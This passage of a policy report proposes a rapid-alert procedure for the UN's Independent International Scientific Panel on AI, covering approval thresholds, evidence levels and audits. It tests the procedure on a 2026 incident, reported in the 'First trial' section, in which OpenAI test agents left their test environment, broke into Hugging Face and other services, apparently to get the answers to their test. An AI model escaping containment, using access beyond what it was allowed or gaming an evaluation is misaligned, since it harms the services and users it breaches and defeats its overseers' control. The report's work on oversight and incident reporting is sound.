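If all 40 members must approve a message, it will rarely go out within a day. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of answering within 24 hours, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 answer in time is then about 13% (0.95^40). If the approval of any three members of a group of five is enough, the chance that at least three answer in time is about 99.9%. The chance of approval is lower in both cases, because some members who answer may object.

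The co-chairs could sign alone, which would be faster still. But both take part in policy debates, and readers might suspect that a warning signed by only the two of them reflected their own opinions. The Secretary-General's signature would attract the most attention from heads of government, but it would also make a technical message political, and it would depend on who holds the office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of António Guterres's successor critical.

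A rotating duty group of five members would avoid most of these problems. A member who disagreed could add a sentence of dissent instead of blocking the message. This would suit the Panel, because the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes its mandate as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

### How many levels?

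WHO's experience suggests that an alert procedure should have more than one level, but not as many as the six-phase pandemic scale used in 2009. The levels could grade the danger itself. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divides loss of control into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" according to how severe and lasting it is. These categories are useful for planning, but they cover only one kind of danger, and officials could disagree over how to apply them. After the Hugging Face breach, they could have spent the first evening arguing over whether it was a deviation or a bounded loss of control, while the platform's users needed to know whether to replace their access tokens.

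Levels based on the state of the evidence would be easier to agree on. Readers would know from the type of message how much the evidence had been checked. The text could then separately describe the harm so far and how far the danger might spread, so that readers didn't mistake weak evidence of a grave danger for strong evidence of a small one.

### May developers and states reply first?

Developers can catch mistakes in a coming announcement, for example by showing that an agent wasn't theirs. They can also stall or threaten to sue, and the longer they know about the announcement, the more time their employees have to sell shares. A government named in it may also need time, particularly if it suspects its own army was involved.

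Twelve hours' warning before a restricted notice would let a company correct an obvious error. Two days would be reasonable before a public advisory, and a week before a full brief. Nobody should have a veto, but the sender should publish any reply next to its own text, as the EU's financial risk board does. If nobody knows whose AI agent was involved, only the victim can reply.

### What stays restricted?

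The UN tells all governments that they will receive the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at the same time, which the Panel presents as a way to "level the information playing field". The UN would break that promise if it warned only rich or friendly countries, but some of the 193 governments might use an unrepaired flaw for spying.

The sender can solve most of this by leaving working attack methods out of every message, including restricted ones, and sharing those methods only with those who can fix the flaw. Ministries would still learn which kinds of system were at risk and what signs of an attack to look for. The sender should also leave out the names of victims and informants unless they agree to be named. Every restriction should expire on a set date unless the sender renews it and gives a reason.

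A secret shared with so many offices may leak within days. The duty group should therefore write a public version of each notice at the start and release it if the news gets out.

### Advise or only describe?

The United Nations University (2025) recommended that scientific bodies of this kind avoid prescribing policy but make their work directly usable for decisions. The sender of an alert could do this by reporting what others have advised, such as Hugging Face's request that its users replace their tokens, or by listing steps with their likely effects. For example, "Closing unused remote logins would block the entry route seen in two hospitals" is a factual claim, but a head of security could easily infer from it what to do.

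Journalists may turn such descriptions into demands anyway, as they did with the Panel's first brief. Even the UN's news service used a headline in which the Panel "calls for stronger safeguards", in an article that Global Issues republished. A member of the duty group should approve the headline and press release along with the text.

### How does an alert end, and who audits it?

Each alert could show a version number, the date of the next update and an expiry date, so that someone who finds it a week later can tell whether it still holds. Corrections should go to everyone who received the original and show the old sentence beside the new one. The Panel already promises to list earlier versions of its first brief on the brief's page.

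Outside reviewers could publish an annual audit of how many hours each step took, which alerts were false and which dangers the group missed. To find the missed dangers, they would compare incidents that later became public with reports the group had received and set aside, so the group would have to record its decisions not to warn.

The reviewers could also check how accurate the group's probabilities were. If the group gave ten claims a 30% chance each, about three should turn out to be true. But with so few cases, any number from one to five would be unsurprising, so it might take many years to show that the group was exaggerating. Until then, the reviewers would learn more from reading individual decisions than from statistics.

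### An illustrative procedure

The procedure below is this report's illustration of how these choices could fit together. No UN body has proposed it. Timing starts when a duty officer receives a checkable report that gets three "yes" answers.

| | Restricted notice | Provisional public advisory | Reviewed brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 14 days | 60 days |
| Readers | Contact offices in all member states; major AI developers | Everyone | Everyone |
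| Evidence | One source with checkable facts | Two sources with separate evidence | All available evidence, after outside review |
| Approval | Three of the five on duty | Four of the five on duty | Broad consensus of the full Panel |
| Time for replies | 12 hours | 2 days | 7 days |
| Expiry | After 14 days unless renewed | After 90 days unless renewed | None, but new versions replace it |

A message should go out before its deadline if it is ready. If the evidence is too weak for an advisory on day 14, the group tells the recipients of the notice what is missing. The group can skip the notice if it has two separate sources and only the public can act, as with faked calls to voters on the day before an election.

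When the trigger is met, the duty group decides whether to issue a notice by estimating how likely the danger is and weighing the cost of precautions against the loss they could prevent. It publishes its likelihood estimate with any notice.

### First trial: Hugging Face

The clock would have started on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face announced the breach.

By 19 July, a restricted notice could have stated with high confidence that an intruder had broken into Hugging Face, because the company had confirmed it. The notice could have added that the company blamed an AI agent, that nobody outside the company had checked this, and that the agent's owner was unknown. It would have passed on the advice about tokens and asked every developer to check whether its own test agents had contacted Hugging Face.

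A notice sent at the 72-hour limit would have reached OpenAI on the day its own monitoring tool raised an alert and its staff began shutting down the test, so OpenAI would have gained almost nothing from it. If the duty group had finished on 17 July, OpenAI might have looked at its agents two days sooner. Other developers and governments would have received a specific request to search their logs, but most of the facts in the notice were already public.

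By 30 July, a public advisory could have stated that OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, since both companies had confirmed it. According to OpenAI, the agents had also used exposed credentials for accounts on four other services. The advisory could have directed defenders to the technical write-up that Hugging Face had published on 29 July. Both companies' evidence was available by 21 July, so a shorter advisory could have appeared on 23 July, after two days for replies.

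This message could most easily have gone wrong in describing the agents' motive. OpenAI had said that the agents acted to get the answers to their test. A truthful advisory would have attributed this explanation to OpenAI and noted that no independent party had examined it. It also could not have stated when the trouble began, because OpenAI employees did not disclose the date, 7 May, until August.

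Developers who read the advisory might have reviewed their old test runs, and Google might have confirmed the breach by its Gemini model sooner. OpenAI was already reviewing its runs and found the Medicare breach by 12 August, so the advisory would probably have made little difference to Australia.

**By 14 September**, the full brief could have used METR and Redwood's investigation, published 19 days earlier, to explain why they disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. It would have appeared a week before the Panel's actual brief. With a 30-day deadline, the brief would have been due on 15 August, before any independent account existed, and the Panel would have had to leave the motive open or rely on OpenAI's account.

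Even the September brief would have missed the Medicare case, because on 14 September Services Australia was only starting to check the flaw that OpenAI had reported.

### Second trial: a first report that proves wrong

In a hypothetical case, two hospitals in different countries report that an AI agent is moving through their networks. Both have hired the same security company, which blames agents running on a popular open-weight model because the intruder's commands arrive faster than a person could type.

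On day 2 the duty group sends a restricted notice stating with high confidence that the intrusions are real. The notice puts the chance that AI agents are responsible at 20% to 60%, with low confidence because both reports rest on one company's judgement. It doesn't name the model. The model's developer says it can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so its answer neither confirms nor rules out the claim. The notice suggests closing unused remote logins and leaving medical systems running. It also says the group will withdraw the claim about AI if it finds evidence in other logs that a person was responsible.

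On day 5, a response team in a third country finds the same intruder after searching its hospitals' logs because of the notice. The fast commands come from an ordinary script that runs the same list every time. When the script fails, nothing happens until somebody logs in and fixes it by hand. The security company looks again and agrees.

The correction goes out on day 6 to everyone who received the notice. It withdraws the claim about AI but keeps the warning about the intrusions, and the case moves to the usual cybersecurity channels. The group reports that it found no sign of an AI agent in three hospitals' logs, but it does not claim that all hospitals are free of one. The auditors later record the AI claim as a false alarm and the intrusion warning as correct.

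This false alarm does little damage, and some hospitals benefit because the criminals were real. It may be more harmful for a clinic whose foreign radiologist lost access for four days.

Suppose instead that the decisive logs arrive on day 20. The group would still have no grounds for a public advisory on day 14, because the two hospitals' reports both depend on one security company. A rule that only counted reports would have allowed the advisory. If the advisory had also named the model, small companies might have stopped using it, and not all of them would have returned after a correction six days later.

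The procedure works less well if a newspaper publishes the notice on day 3. The group would then release its public version, but the first headline might leave out the range of 20% to 60%, and many readers would see only the words "AI" and "hospitals".

### What could start now?

The Panel could test much of this under its present mandate. The resolution lets it form working groups and consult outside experts informally, so it could appoint five members to receive voluntary reports and draft short thematic briefs marked provisional. It could also publish a trigger and rules for urgent decisions. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says governments couldn't agree on detailed rules for the Panel. The co-chairs and vice-chairs must therefore write its working methods.

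The restricted notice has a weaker legal basis. The Panel's mandate covers scientific reports that synthesize existing research, and it excludes military AI. Reading it to include a confidential service for security offices would be a stretch. The existing briefings to the General Assembly are no substitute. The co-chairs gave one on 19 June 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal the day before, but nobody at the briefing could have known.

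A new resolution could authorise restricted notices, set up a list of national contact offices and allow the duty group to investigate new events, including those that might involve an army. The review that begins in September 2027 would be a natural occasion for it. The Assembly could also ask companies to answer the group's questions, though its resolutions would not oblige them to.

Funding is a separate problem. Keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. The Panel's members have other jobs, and the resolution provides secretariat support only within existing resources. It encourages donations from governments, foundations and companies, as long as the UN makes them public. But if AI developers paid for the desk, people would doubt its independence the first time it decided not to warn about one of them. Finlay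 and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund like the one that supports the IPCC, but they would use it to help poorer governments and researchers take part in discussions.

A UN resolution cannot compel reporting. That would require a treaty obliging states to notify the UN, and national laws obliging companies to tell their governments first. Without these, the desk would receive reports mainly from victims who had already noticed a problem and from companies that chose to report.

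### One body or two?

Governments that distrust one another may accept the Panel's findings because the Panel seems to have no stake in how alarming they are. But an expert who signed a warning in July has a stake in finding in September that the danger was real. If the warning was wrong, governments that disliked the Panel's annual report for other reasons could cite the mistake to dismiss all of it, including its findings on jobs or child safety.

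Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel's value comes from its independence, and that without it the Panel would be hard to distinguish from the field's many interest groups. They thought the Panel had not yet shown how it secures that independence. Oweke adds that no equivalent institution could take over if the Panel lost its authority. Alarms would put the Panel's reputation at risk several times a year.

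In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested in its press release that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term that diplomats associate with the Security Council. The Panel could defend the phrase, since AI agents cross borders. But it was writing two months after the event and had time to choose its words, whereas a duty group would have a few hours.

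A separate body could issue the alerts, and the Panel could review them afterwards. The famine monitoring system has a similar arrangement, in which one group of experts makes a finding and another checks it. The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board could issue the alerts, but it is an internal group that advises senior UN officials on all the sciences, so it would need AI specialists and a new role. A small alert office would be a better fit. Government AI institutes could also run a joint service, which would have better access to models, but countries without an institute would trust it less.

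Separation would not protect the Panel completely. Hindustan Times reported the Panel's brief as something "the UN" had called for, and readers who already confuse the Panel with the UN are unlikely to distinguish it from a UN alert office. Both bodies would also need the same few experts. Oweke describes UN agencies already fighting over mandates and donors' money, and a new office would add to that competition.

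Two bodies still make more sense in the long run, because the people who issue an alert should not also assess it. But an office created now, before companies or states have any duty to report to it, would rely mostly on news reports. The Panel could first run a trial for a year or two in which members who sign an alert take no part in writing the brief on the same event. If the trial produced a false alarm and governments trusted the annual report less because of it, that would be a good reason to give the job of issuing alerts to another body.
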